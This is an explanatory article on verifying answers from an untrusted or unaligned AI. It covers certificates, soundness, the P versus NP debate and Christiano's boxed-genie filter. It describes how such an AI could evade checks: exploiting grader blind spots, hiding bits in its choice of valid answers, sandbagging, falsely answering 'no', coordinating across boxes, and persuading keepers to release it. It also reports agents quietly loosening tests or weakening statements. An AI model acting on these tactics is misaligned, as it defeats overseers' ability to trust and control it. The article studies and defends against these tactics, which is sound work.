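# How well people can check what they ask of a possibly unaligned AI, and what that means for risk

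## What it means to check an answer from an untrusted AI

In work on AI safety, verifiability means how reliably, and with how much effort, people can tell a good answer from a bad one that only looks good. It matters for any AI system, since all of them make mistakes, but it matters most for an unaligned AI, whose aims differ from its users' and which may answer in ways that serve its own. Whether anyone can safely use such a system depends a good deal on the request, which can be anything from a single fact to a proof, a program or a plan.

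Take two requests to the same AI. One is to split 8,051 into prime factors, and the other is to write a plan for governing a country. To the factoring request the AI replies 83 × 97. Anyone with a pencil can multiply the two numbers, get 8,051, and confirm with a few small divisions that neither factor splits further. How the AI found the numbers, and what it hoped to gain by them, makes no difference. Nor could it have offered a rival answer, because every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors. (Whether checking is easier than finding in general is the matter of a famous problem in computer science, P versus NP.)

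Multiplying the proposed factors of a number shows whether they are right, but no comparable check exists for a plan for a country. Every paragraph of the plan may be persuasive, and it may still contain a rule on emergency powers whose use becomes clear only ten years later. People also disagree about what the plan should achieve. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls tasks like this "unverifiable" because the request does not settle which plans are acceptable, and the answer depends on who evaluates them. Having many acceptable plans would not itself be a problem, since a checker could accept them all. But when acceptability depends on the evaluator, an untrusted AI needs only the reader's approval to pass off a bad plan, whereas wrong factors would fail the multiplication.

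### Barstad's two scales

This form of the question goes back to a series of posts by Tor Økland Barstad, though Paul Christiano had earlier posed a similar puzzle about an untrustworthy genie. *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* (Barstad, 2022) asks what people could do if a superintelligent artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived before anyone knew how to align it. Barstad assumes for the sake of argument that the system is confined to a "box" and can't hack its way out, but expects it to be extremely good at predicting which answers look good to people.

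Barstad then proposes a scale of uses from safer to more dangerous. At the safe end, people keep the AI in its box, ask it only multiplication questions and let it reply only yes or no. At the dangerous end, they let it onto the internet. He also places building complex machinery on the AI's instructions near the dangerous end. A second scale ranks requests by how hard it is for the AI to make people falsely believe they got what they asked for. A proof of a mathematical conjecture, for example, is much harder to fake than most things. He hopes people can start with requests whose results are hard to fake, ask for small programs they can inspect instead of direct answers, and use those programs to check a wider range of requests. He doesn't claim to have a watertight argument for this, only an outline that might bring the risk down "to way less than 50%".

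The length of an answer doesn't determine how hard it is to fake. "Should the central bank raise interest rates?" takes a one-word answer, and an AI could easily disguise a false one. A formal proof may fill a thousand pages and yet be nearly impossible to fake. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an older analysis of oracles (AIs restricted to answering questions), makes a similar point about short answers. Limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow down any attempt to persuade its keepers, but it could still use its answers to push human affairs in a chosen direction.

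Barstad later used the term "test range" for the tasks on which people can test an AI's output safely and reliably. The range includes listing prime numbers, because a short program can test each number, choosing chess moves, because people can let programs play each other, and predicting the results of experiments from past data. Writing instructions for machines that copy a strawberry at the molecular level falls outside it, because people can't safely and reliably test whether the machines would do this in the spirit of the request. Barstad thought that most requests that would actually help people also fall outside the range.

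*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay about AI in university mathematics, reaches much the same view. A student can put a claimed solution back into a differential equation and see at once whether it fits. Ill-structured modelling and research-level arguments have no such bounded check, and checking them takes the full competence that the student hoped the AI would supply. The essay also claims that AI is most useful for exactly the tasks that lack an easy check, which seems too sweeping. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts protein folding and new mathematical proofs among the things people can verify without understanding how the machine reached them, and neither is a trivial use.

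In 2022 this was a thought experiment, but it is now a practical matter. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026, with machine-checkable versions of only about 42% of the main results and a warning that some of the rest could have issues. The paper also describes small decisions that AI agents make during such work without anyone's approval, such as replacing a statement with an easier one or loosening a test. It notes that most human operators never open the record where these decisions appear.

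### The parts of a check

Soundness and completeness are two basic terms from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover before accepting its claim. A check is *sound* if bad answers fail it and *complete* if good answers, properly supported, pass it. For example, we can check a claimed factorisation of 8,051 by multiplying the factors. This check rejects 83 × 98, because the product is not 8,051, and accepts every correct factorisation. A verifier who rejected everything would have perfect soundness but would be useless. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) adds that soundness must hold even when the prover chooses its strategy adversarially, which matters a great deal when the prover is an untrusted AI.

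A *certificate* is extra material supplied with an answer to make it quick to check. If the question is whether 8,051 is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself), a bare "yes" takes work to check, while "yes, 83 divides it" takes one division. Näher, Schweitzer and colleagues built a theory of ordinary software on this idea. A certifying algorithm returns a witness with its output, and the user checks that the witness proves the output correct for that input, without having to trust the algorithm. Eigner and colleagues recommend the same approach for AI research, with an untrusted finder and a small trusted checker. If the finder is faulty, a check may fail, but a false statement still cannot pass.

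All of this requires a *specification*, a precise statement of what an answer must satisfy. The *specification gap* is the difference between what the specification says and what the asker wanted. If the asker had written only "give two whole numbers whose product is 8,051", the worthless answer 1 × 8,051 would pass. Eigner and colleagues point out that in formal mathematics, a translation that turns "odd" into "prime" can still yield a statement that the proof software accepts. The software's verdict is then correct, but it applies to a different statement from the one intended. A reader replying to Barstad's post thought this gap was the weak spot of machine-checkable proofs. Finding the right specification is among the hardest parts of proving software correct, and it is also the part people would least want to hand to an unfriendly AI.

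An *absence claim* is a claim that something is nowhere present, such as "this code has no hidden flaw". Such claims take a lot of work to check even in favourable conditions. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the case of an organiser who wants to know that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots.) The organiser picks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and compares it with fixed records. If there is a conflict anywhere, a single check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding it. If the schedule breaks just one of 200 requirements, the organiser must check 190 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict. Checking a large program for flaws is harder still, because nobody can list every place and form in which a flaw might occur.

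In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, a single failed check ends the review with a rejection, so each extra check helps catch false claims but also makes a true claim more likely to be rejected by mistake. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of checks, a faultless schedule passes all 190 checks only about 15% of the time. A reviewer with limited attention therefore has to trade off soundness (rejecting false claims) against completeness (accepting true ones).

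The last term, *remaining freedom*, is the choice an AI still has among the answers that would pass the check. An AI asked for the factors of 8,051 can choose only their order, 83 × 97 or 97 × 83. If asked for a program that sorts a list of names, it can choose among thousands of correct programs. Better soundness does not remove this freedom, because none of those answers is wrong. But an AI that can pick freely from 1,024 acceptable answers can hide ten bits of information in its choice, and over many answers those bits add up to a message.

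### Honest mistakes and chosen deceptions

Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, recalls that Anderson and Roger Needham described computer security as "programming Satan's computer", where an opponent chooses what goes wrong and when. Ordinary reliable software has to cope with what Schneier calls Murphy's computer, where errors occur at random.

A check's average error rate is a fair guide to how well it will catch honest mistakes. If it has caught 99% of past errors, it will probably catch about that share of similar ones. Against a deceptive AI, the user needs to know how the check handles the worst answer the AI can find. Suppose that 1% of bad answers would pass and that the AI can rehearse the check in private. It then needs about a hundred attempts, on average, to find a bad answer that passes, and it submits that one. The check fails to stop it,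 even though the average error rate is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues raise this objection to the common practice of using one language model to grade another. Such graders agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour some answers for their length or position on the page, and a deceptive AI could exploit those biases.

Auditing a sample of answers has a related weakness, because it estimates how often an AI gives bad answers and can easily miss a single important one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends asking an oracle only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, and then thoroughly testing perhaps a thousand of its answers. People must choose these at random after the oracle has answered, since an oracle that can work out which questions will be tested may answer those differently. If all thousand answers pass, people can be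 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the oracle's answers are bad. But if the oracle has answered 100,000 questions and lied only on the one that mattered, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses the lie. The method also gives no direct evidence about questions that people could not solve at all, and an AI may well be able to recognise those questions.

### A simple expression for risk

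The pieces fit together in a rough formula, offered as an illustration and not as something anyone has measured:

expected loss = chance that a bad answer is offered × chance that it passes the check × harm if it is acted on

Suppose an AI gives only bad answers, and each has a 1% chance of passing a check. Over 100 requests, the chance that at least one bad answer passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. For an honest AI that errs on 5% of requests and faces the same check, that chance is only about 5%. The protocols in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* are much stronger checks, which keep the chance of accepting any one false claim below 2<sup>−23</sup>, about one in eight million. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 100 hostile attempts succeeds is less than one in 80,000.

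These figures are based on each attempt being independent of the others. Attempts aren't independent when a check has a blind spot, because an AI that has found it can use it every time. The harm term varies at least as much as the others. A wrong factor may waste an afternoon, while a bad plan of government may do far more harm.

The formula leaves out three things, and the most awkward is the harm that merely reading an answer can do. In the formula, an answer can do harm only after someone acts on it, but a person has to read an answer to check it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* cites games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a human gatekeeper to release him, using only argument. He succeeded in three of five games, although the gatekeepers had a $10 reward for refusing. Five games with one human persuader are weak evidence about AI, but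 they show that reading an answer is not automatically safe.

Some checks become possible only after people have acted. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* gives thalidomide as an example of "shaky verification", because chemists could make the drug before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Even a perfectly accurate check may then come too late to prevent the harm. Most of the plan for governing a country can likewise be checked only after people have acted on it.

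Finally, the AI may refuse to answer, or claim that it cannot. Barstad conceded in the discussion under his post that a system might pretend to be less capable than it is. The formula counts a refusal as no loss because no bad answer passes, but people may go without a cure or a warning that the AI could have given them. They also have little to test. Anyone can confirm the factors of a 600-digit number if an AI returns them, but if it reports that it failed to find any, no one can tell from that report alone whether it was unable to find them or is withholding them.

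## Whether checking is easier than producing

Much of the hope for using an untrusted AI safely rests on the claim that checking work is easier than producing it. If this were always true, people could give hard problems to a system more capable than themselves and still judge its answers. Computer science supports the claim for one large class of problems, and its defenders also cite many everyday examples. Both kinds of support have limits, which matter most when the producer wants to deceive.

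### P, NP and co-NP

Suppose a conference organiser wants to know whether 200 talks will fit into ten time slots, given a list of pairs of talks that must not clash. Computer scientists treat this as one problem with many cases, one for each list, and ask how fast the work grows as the list gets longer. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The organiser's problem is in NP because a timetable is such a certificate, and a computer can check it by confirming that no listed pair shares a slot. Finding a timetable can take far longer, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every list.

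*co-NP* is the class of problems whose "no" answers have certificates that are quick to check. "Are these talks impossible to schedule?" is in co-NP, because a working timetable proves that the answer is no. But if the talks are impossible to schedule, no known kind of short proof covers every case. The organiser could try every possible timetable, but 200 talks and ten slots allow 10<sup>200</sup> of them.

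Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly doesn't need a certificate. John D. Cook (2024) states the open question in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*: if a computer can verify a solution to a problem in polynomial time, can it also solve the problem in polynomial time? Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no (P ≠ NP).

A proof of P ≠ NP would show that at least one problem has quick checks for its "yes" answers but no quick method that solves every case. This is much weaker than the general claim that checking is easier than producing. The proof would not show how hard the typical case is, and it would not apply to problems outside NP. It would also leave open whether absence claims like "no timetable exists" always have short certificates, which is the separate question of whether NP equals co-NP. Most experts also expect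 that answer to be no. Interactive proofs exist for every problem in co-NP, but they only work for questions with an exact mathematical statement.

### Two uses of the claim in AI

Developers train many chat models on human judgements of their answers. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike expects this to start failing once AI takes on tasks that people can't reliably evaluate. He proposes having AI help with the evaluation, on the principle that evaluating is easier than generating. If one model writes a code base too large for anyone to review, a second model can point to a suspicious line and give an input that makes the code fail. A person can confirm that bug much faster than they could have found it. Leike supports the principle by citing the belief that NP is larger than P. He also points out that spectators can tell who is winning a game without being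 able to play it well, and that people can choose between smartphones without being able to build one.

Leike reports one experiment his own team ran on the idea. People found more flaws in summaries when they also had critiques written by a language model. This held for AI summaries, human summaries, and human summaries with a deliberate subtle flaw, though Leike describes the effect as still fairly subtle. He also names exceptions to the principle. For example, encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption.

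Leike imagined tasks arranged in levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with an assistant they trained only on level one, and so on. He saw a serious difficulty in that a system may be better than its overseers at identifying a task's level, and could then behave well only on tasks they can check.

The AI researcher Jason Wei drew a different conclusion in 2025. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He gives five conditions for a task to be verifiable in this sense:

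1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. People can check many solutions at the same time.
4. The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions, and doesn't merely pass or fail them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks it has been given, and that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. But he notes that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would struggle to become popular. This evidence therefore comes almost entirely from tasks that are easy to check, and offers little comparison with tasks that are hard to check.

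Wei says that checking is sometimes as hard as producing, or harder. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes years, though proposing it takes seconds. He adds that people can make checking easier by preparing for it, with an answer key for a mathematics contest or a good set of tests for a program.

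These conditions make a check useful for training, but a check can meet all five and still let a deceptive AI's bad work through. The fourth is the weak one, because a test can track quality closely across ordinary solutions and still pass a bad solution that exploits a gap in the test. Training on the test then rewards that solution too. Wei's example of a website like Instagram has this problem. A team of engineers needs years to write the site, and any layperson can quickly see whether it works, but not whether it leaks passwords.

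### A program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the claim that checking is generally easier than producing. He argues that people get this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition. They can therefore conclude only that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, which he calls a less impressive claim.

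His counterexample is a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Producing one is easy, since a single instruction to print "hello" will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it halts.

Some programs are easy to check despite Turing's result. Anyone can see that the one-line program halts. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show this, though that could take longer than the age of the universe. But if a program never halts, there is no point at which simply running it shows this. "This program never stops" is therefore an absence claim, and no sound method can confirm every true claim of this kind.

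Commenters answered that the example compares an easy version of producing with the hardest version of checking. The producer can choose any halting program, while the checker has to judge whatever program is submitted. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. It's easy to make a twelve-inch pile, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". The checker can, however, just ask for a taller pile.

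People can also send back a program if they can't tell whether it will halt, and ask for a plainer one. The commenter's example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. Another commenter suggested accepting only programs that contain no loops and never call themselves. All such programs halt, so the test is sound, but it is incomplete because it also rejects a huge number of other programs that halt. Sending back everything doubtful involves the same tradeoff. It loses little when plain answers are plentiful, but a lot when every useful answer is complicated, as with a web browser, which no one could write without loops.

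Others wanted the producer to supply a proof with its answer. One reply pointed out that in complexity theory, to verify means to check a proof, and Wentworth's producer hands over a program with no proof that it halts. People could ask for both and reject any pair whose proof is too hard to follow. A more mathematical reply added that for a fixed yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can ignore the proof and run the solving method. This is correct, but it helps only if the checker has a solving method it can trust, which it doesn't when the only known solver is the untrusted AI.

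Another response to Wentworth's post disputes the sand pile argument. A checker can send back a borderline answer only after noticing that it is borderline, and a hostile producer looks for bad answers that seem clearly good. Requiring clear-cut answers removes the ones that leave a checker unsure, but not the wrong ones that a checker feels sure are right, which are worse for safety.

### A product of two primes

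One commenter proposed the semiprime, a number that is the product of exactly two primes, as a better example. A computer can multiply two 1,000-digit primes in a fraction of a second to get a number of about 2,000 digits. Someone who receives only the product has no known general way to check whether it is a semiprime except by factoring it, and no published method for ordinary computers can do that in a usable time.

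If the producer also hands over the two primes, checking becomes easy again. The checker multiplies them, compares the result with the original number, and runs a primality test on each factor, which is fast even at this size. So the claim "this is a semiprime" can be easy to produce and very hard to check alone, but easy to check with the primes as a certificate.

The certificate also proves that the number has no third prime factor, because prime factorisation is unique. Few claims that something is absent are backed by a theorem like this. A list of a contract's harmless clauses proves that the contract has no harmful ones only if someone has also checked that the list is complete and that each clause is harmless in combination with the rest.

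A record of the random choices used to make an object can serve as a more general kind of certificate. Suppose someone makes an object by a quick, known procedure that uses 100 random bits. A checker who sees only the object may have to try up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations, about 10<sup>30</sup>, to find out how it was made. With a record of the bits, the checker only has to run the procedure once. This works when the procedure guarantees the property people care about. For many requests no one knows such a procedure, and an unaligned AI may have reasons to withhold the record even where one exists.

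### Flaws and the absence of flaws

Commenters on Wentworth's post then argued about software that might contain a hidden flaw. Some granted that it's extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but held that a correct report of one is usually easy to confirm. They concluded that AI critics could search for problems and people could confirm what the critics find. One commenter cited the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants write innocent-looking programs that secretly misbehave. In the results the commenter had looked at, laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. The commenter asked for an example of a flaw that is very hard to confirm even after it has been pointed out, and nobody gave one.

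The other side replied that confirming individual flaws never shows that none are left. People may fix a hundred bugs that an AI reports, one after another, and still have no good reason to believe the program is free of bugs. The other side also argued that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence that unrecognisable flaws are rare, because people would not have noticed such flaws.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree about what to conclude when a critic finds nothing. Suppose that one program in five contains a hidden flaw and that a critic finds 90% of such flaws. If it reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 20% to about 2.4%. If a second critic with the same hit rate also reports nothing, the chance falls to about 0.25%, provided that the two don't tend to miss the same flaws. Repeated searches can therefore give good evidence that a program has no hidden flaw,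 but never proof. Being able to confirm reported flaws easily protects people against false alarms, but not against critics that stay silent. If the critics share the hidden aims of the AI that wrote the program and keep quiet about every deliberate flaw, their silence leaves the chance of one at 20%.

The argument from unobserved examples is also weaker than it first looks. Commenters replied that people can look at how long known flaws took to find. If many took a hundred hours or several years, others are probably still hidden. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake. Once Heawood had shown how Kempe's method fails, other mathematicians could confirm it without much trouble. Kempe's proof thus supports both the claim that flaws are easier to confirm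 than to find and the worry that a bad answer can be accepted for years, even when its author is not trying to fool anyone.

A more direct test is to plant flaws. Leike suggests taking a real answer from an AI, having a person or another AI put a subtle flaw into it, and showing evaluators either the original or the flawed version. Only some evaluators get an AI assistant. Because the experimenters know where the flaw is, they can count how often evaluators miss it. However, a member of Leike's audience pointed out that evaluators might learn to notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. Also, a deceptive AI would not pick its flaws at random, so evaluators who catch 90% of planted flaws might catch far fewer of the ones it chose.

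How reliably checkers must catch errors depends on what is at stake. A defender of Wentworth's view said that if missing an error in a paper meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review papers. A commenter replied that if making an error meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write them either. The commenter thought that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, as it does among people. That standard is reasonable for a contractor who has a reputation to lose and many more jobs to do, but much less so for an AI that needs to get a fraud past the checker only once.

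### Refrigerators and air conditioners

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth expects that if he researched any one of the things he has bought, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed and would have paid to fix. Manufacturers gain nothing by fixing flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

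Several commenters thought this argument missed the point. One who shares Christiano's outlook replied that the post attacks the claim that verification is *easy*, when the actual claim is that it is *easier than generation*. A refrigerator with an unnoticed fault counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than finding the fault. Other commenters said they could tell that a bottle is watertight or that a pepper grinder grinds without knowing how to make either.

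Checking can be easier than producing and still be more than a user can manage. If a program takes 10,000 hours to write and 1,000 hours to check thoroughly, checking is ten times easier, but a user with a free afternoon can't do it. Checking can also be feasible without being easier than producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is no easier than adding them, but a computer can do either in an instant. Comparing the effort of checking and producing shows whether delegation saves work, but its safety depends on whether the people involved have the time and resources for a sound check, however hard the work would have been to do themselves.

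Wentworth's reply in the thread applies whichever claim is meant. He argues that people can readily get others to supply the properties of a product that are easy to check, which leaves the properties they can't check. His example is a desk and screen that leave him with a sore neck hours later, for reasons that take some effort to work out. He argues that a single property would be enough to prevent safe delegation to an AI if survival depended on it and people couldn't verify it, and he suggests the absence of strategic deception as one such property. A commenter objected that deception comes in many forms, that people can test for some of them, and that these tests would also show how prone a training method is to produce deceptive systems. Such tests would provide useful evidence, though mainly about the forms people have thought of.

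A further comment, on Wentworth's side, gives the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by the buyer's own long-term values. The buyer can't write down a test for this, and so couldn't check a supposed proof of it either. Another commenter replied that the example has nothing to do with P and NP, because nobody has stated it as a computational problem, let alone one that needs too many steps. This seems right, and it makes the refrigerator a case of the specification gap, which more computing power wouldn't close.

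The household goods are weak evidence. Wentworth agreed that his claim is testable but said that testing it would be costly, and he offered no survey. Manufacturers also differ from an unaligned AI because their products' faults come mostly from neglect and are seldom deliberate, and because they face returns and lawsuits.

He had, however, tested one product in 2022. A portable air conditioner with one hose blows room air out of the window, and warm air leaks in to replace it. A second hose lets the machine draw in outside air instead. Wentworth thought that one-hose machines sell well only because buyers don't notice the waste. Writing as johnswentworth (2022), in *Preregistration*, he described his test before running it, and Christiano gave his own prediction in the replies. Christiano estimated the share of the cooling that a one-hose machine loses as

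(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

If it is 90°F outside, 80°F inside and 115°F at the exhaust, the loss is 10/35, or about 29%. A machine without that loss would cool about 40% more. Christiano predicted 33% to 43%, while Wentworth expected at least 50%, most likely about 100%.

*Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022) gives the outcome. Wentworth made the second hose out of cardboard and hung thermometers around the room and outdoors, where it was 85–88°F for most of the test. He measured how much cooler the room was than the air outside:

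| Setting | One hose | Two hoses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low fan | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High fan | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |
| Machine off | 13.1°F | 13.1°F | none |

Both men's predictions were far too high. This may be because the room stayed 13.1°F cooler than outdoors even with the machine off, as the last row shows. Wentworth then compared the room with its own machine-off temperature. By this measure, on the high fan, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F and two hoses by 5.1°F, which is the doubling he had expected. He warned readers to be suspicious of this analysis because he had not registered it in advance. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. The air outside had cooled to 82°F during the machine-off test, and if we instead subtract 13.1°F from each figure in the table, the second hose improves cooling by about 63% on the high fan and 28% on the low.

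Wentworth concluded that a $20 hose was obviously worth adding to a $300–500 machine. A commenter with experience of shipping products disagreed. A second hose may require a bigger box and a new design, and people who want two-hose machines can already buy them. The one-hose machine had also cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than many people like. An independent review, *Whynter Elite ARC-122DS Air Conditioner Review*, later found that one two-hose machine was hardly more efficient than some one-hose models and cooled about as well. The review compared different machines, so it can't isolate the effect of the hose, but it makes a large overlooked advantage less likely.

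A buyer can find out in about an hour whether a single-hose air conditioner cools the bedroom. But two well-informed people could not settle how much better it would work with a second hose, even though they used a formula, written predictions and many thermometers, and no one had designed the machine to mislead them.

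## A yes-or-no question with a mathematical certificate

For many mathematical questions, though not for one like which air conditioner to buy, an AI can supply a certificate that proves its answer. A computer can check the certificate without anyone reading it, so people need to see only a "yes" or "no". A question checked this way is about the safest request anyone could make of an unaligned AI, and much of the thinking about it goes back to a puzzle about a genie.

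### The genie and the filter

In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010), Paul Christiano imagined a genie that is far cleverer than all human scientists and engineers combined and wants to destroy human civilisation. It sits in a bottle and can communicate only through a filter, which the bottle's owner can program to do anything to its messages. The owner can also destroy the genie, release it into another world where it can't affect ours, or conjure new genies at will. The genie wants to be released more than it wants anything else, including the end of civilisation.

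Christiano had the owner ask only for things that a computer can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. His first idea was a filter that passes any valid proof and blocks everything else. He rejected it because the genie could choose among all the valid proofs, and could pick one containing a coded threat that tricks its reader into giving the genie more influence.

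In his second version, the filter checks the proof, keeps it hidden and reports only whether the genie succeeded. The genie can't get a false "yes" through, because that would require a valid proof. It also can't send a message through the timing of its answer, because the filter accepts proofs for ten minutes and always reports exactly when that time is up. Otherwise, the genie could convey about nine extra bits by choosing which second to answer in.

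Christiano had suggested a way to build the bottle in an earlier post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run a program in encrypted form, so that nobody without the secret key can learn anything from the run. An AI inside such a program could affect the world only through whatever its keepers chose to decrypt. *FHE can't save us* estimates that this would take 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount of computation, so one hour of the AI's work would take between six weeks and 114 years.

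### From one bit to a whole answer

The owner learns from a "yes" only that a genie has found a proof. Christiano used a standard trick to recover the proof itself. The owner asks one genie for a proof one bit long, the next for a proof two bits long, and so on until a genie succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length that begins with 0. The owner takes the first bit to be 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no", then works out the remaining bits with further questions. The result is the first proof in dictionary order among the shortest that the genies can find.

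A smaller request shows how the second stage works. Suppose the owner wants the smallest factor of 91, other than 1 and 91, as a seven-bit binary number. Each question is whether 91 has such a factor beginning with certain bits. To get a "yes", a genie must give the filter a factor beginning with those bits, and the filter checks it by division. The table shows each question and the range of numbers it covers, first when all the genies are honest and then when one lies.

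| Question | All genies honest | Fourth genie lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0… (0–63): yes | 0… (0–63): yes |
| 2 | 00… (0–31): yes | 00… (0–31): yes |
| 3 | 000… (0–15): yes | 000… (0–15): yes |
| 4 | 0000… (0–7): yes | 0000… (0–7): **no** (false) |
| 5 | 00000… (0–3): no | 00010… (8–11): no |
| 6 | 000010… (4–5): no | 000110… (12–13): yes |
| 7 | 0000110 (6): no | 0001100 (12): no |
| Result | 0000111 = 7 | 0001101 = 13 |

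In the right-hand column, the fourth genie knows that 7 is a factor but withholds it, so the filter returns "no". The other six answers are true, but this one lie leads the owner to 13 instead of 7. Dividing 91 by 13 doesn't expose the lie, because 13 is also a factor, though not the smallest.

Getting 13 instead of 7 does no harm. But some valid proofs that run to millions of bits could carry a message to the reader, and enough well-placed lies could lead the owner to one of them. jimrandomh, commenting on paulfchristiano's post, described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you".

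The owner can close this gap by demanding a certificate for "no" as well. For 91, the full factorisation 7 × 13 is enough, provided the filter confirms that both numbers are prime. Because prime factorisation is unique, 91 has no other factors to consider. The fourth genie can no longer support its "no", because the factorisation includes a factor between 0 and 7. An honest "no" to the fifth question still passes, because neither 7 nor 13 lies between 0 and 3. If a genie supplies neither certificate, the filter reports "no answer", which the owner must never treat as a "no".

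Factoring is unusually convenient. Once the filter has the factorisation, it could release the smallest prime and skip the seven questions. Satisfiability, the problem of whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, is more like the conference timetable, because there is no known short proof for every "no". Another commenter, apophenia, pointed out that a genie could then use "no" to send bits of its own choosing.

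### Eighty questions

Christiano estimated that his method needs two questions per bit, because finding the length of an *n*-bit proof takes about *n* questions and finding its contents takes about *n* more. A 100-bit proof needs about 200 questions, while a search without the genies would have more than 10<sup>30</sup> candidates to try. But a trillion-bit proof would need two trillion questions, which would take 38 million years if they were asked one after another at ten minutes each.

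He also described a faster method that needs only about 80 questions for a proof of that length. The first 40 find the length by halving the range of possibilities each time. The filter then adds random conditions, each of which about half of all possible proofs satisfy. One condition might be that a randomly chosen set of the proof's bits contains an even number of 1s. If a million valid proofs exist, about one is left after 20 conditions. Another 40 questions, again by halving, find how many conditions the genies can satisfy. The last genie then hands over a whole proof, but it can't choose which, because it can find only one that will pass. The 80 questions take a little over 13 hours.

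This method yields a random valid proof. If one valid proof in a million contains a threat, a genie with a free choice can always submit that one, while a random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. The genies could regain some choice by falsely answering "no". For example, if they pretend that they can't satisfy the last ten conditions, about a thousand valid proofs remain for the final genie to choose from.

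### Genies that cooperate

Christiano relied on punishment to prevent genies from falsely answering "no". The owner destroys every genie that fails to produce a proof, even if its task was impossible. A genie that withholds a proof therefore gives up its own release, and only later genies can benefit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the genies could cooperate without contact. Each could work out that the others are in a similar position, predict what they will do, and settle on the same plan. The commenter nshepperd gave an example with genies that want to make paperclips, staples, buckets and spoons. They could all hold back until the owner receives a proof that manipulates people into releasing a new genie, which then pursues a compromise among their goals. The spoon genie would get some spoons, though fewer than if it ruled the world alone.

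The commenter cousin_it agreed and compared this to scenarios that he and Wei Dai had discussed that autumn. In these scenarios, an AI might consider many possible worlds outside its box and use its own program as evidence of which one it is in. It might conclude that people are running many boxed AIs, and then conspire with AIs it has had no contact with.

Christiano answered that no later favour could repay a genie for losing what it wants most. If an AI cares only about whether its owner presses a reward button before a punishment button, another AI's later escape is worth nothing to it. jimrandomh accepted this reasoning but doubted that a real AI would have such preferences. An AI might expect, for instance, that taking over the world would let it undo its punishment in some unforeseen way.

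About two years later, Wei Dai suggested that a genie could commit to cooperating before it has found a proof, when it doesn't yet know whether it will gain or lose from the arrangement. People similarly buy fire insurance before they know whose house will burn. Christiano replied that he had learned much since 2010 and that "This scheme doesn't work." He added a note to *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* crediting Wei Dai and cousin_it. According to an earlier note there, the underlying difficulty is that nobody can prove even simple statements about what a rational agent will do. For example, an AI that wants its reward button pressed might refuse to press it, in case it is in a simulation and the real reward depends on its refusal.

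This discussion contains no evidence that actual AI systems would coordinate like this. But the scheme's safety depended on ruling out such coordination, and Christiano couldn't. The objection affects only the "no" answers, because a sound filter rejects invalid proofs even if the genies coordinate.

### Proof by questioning

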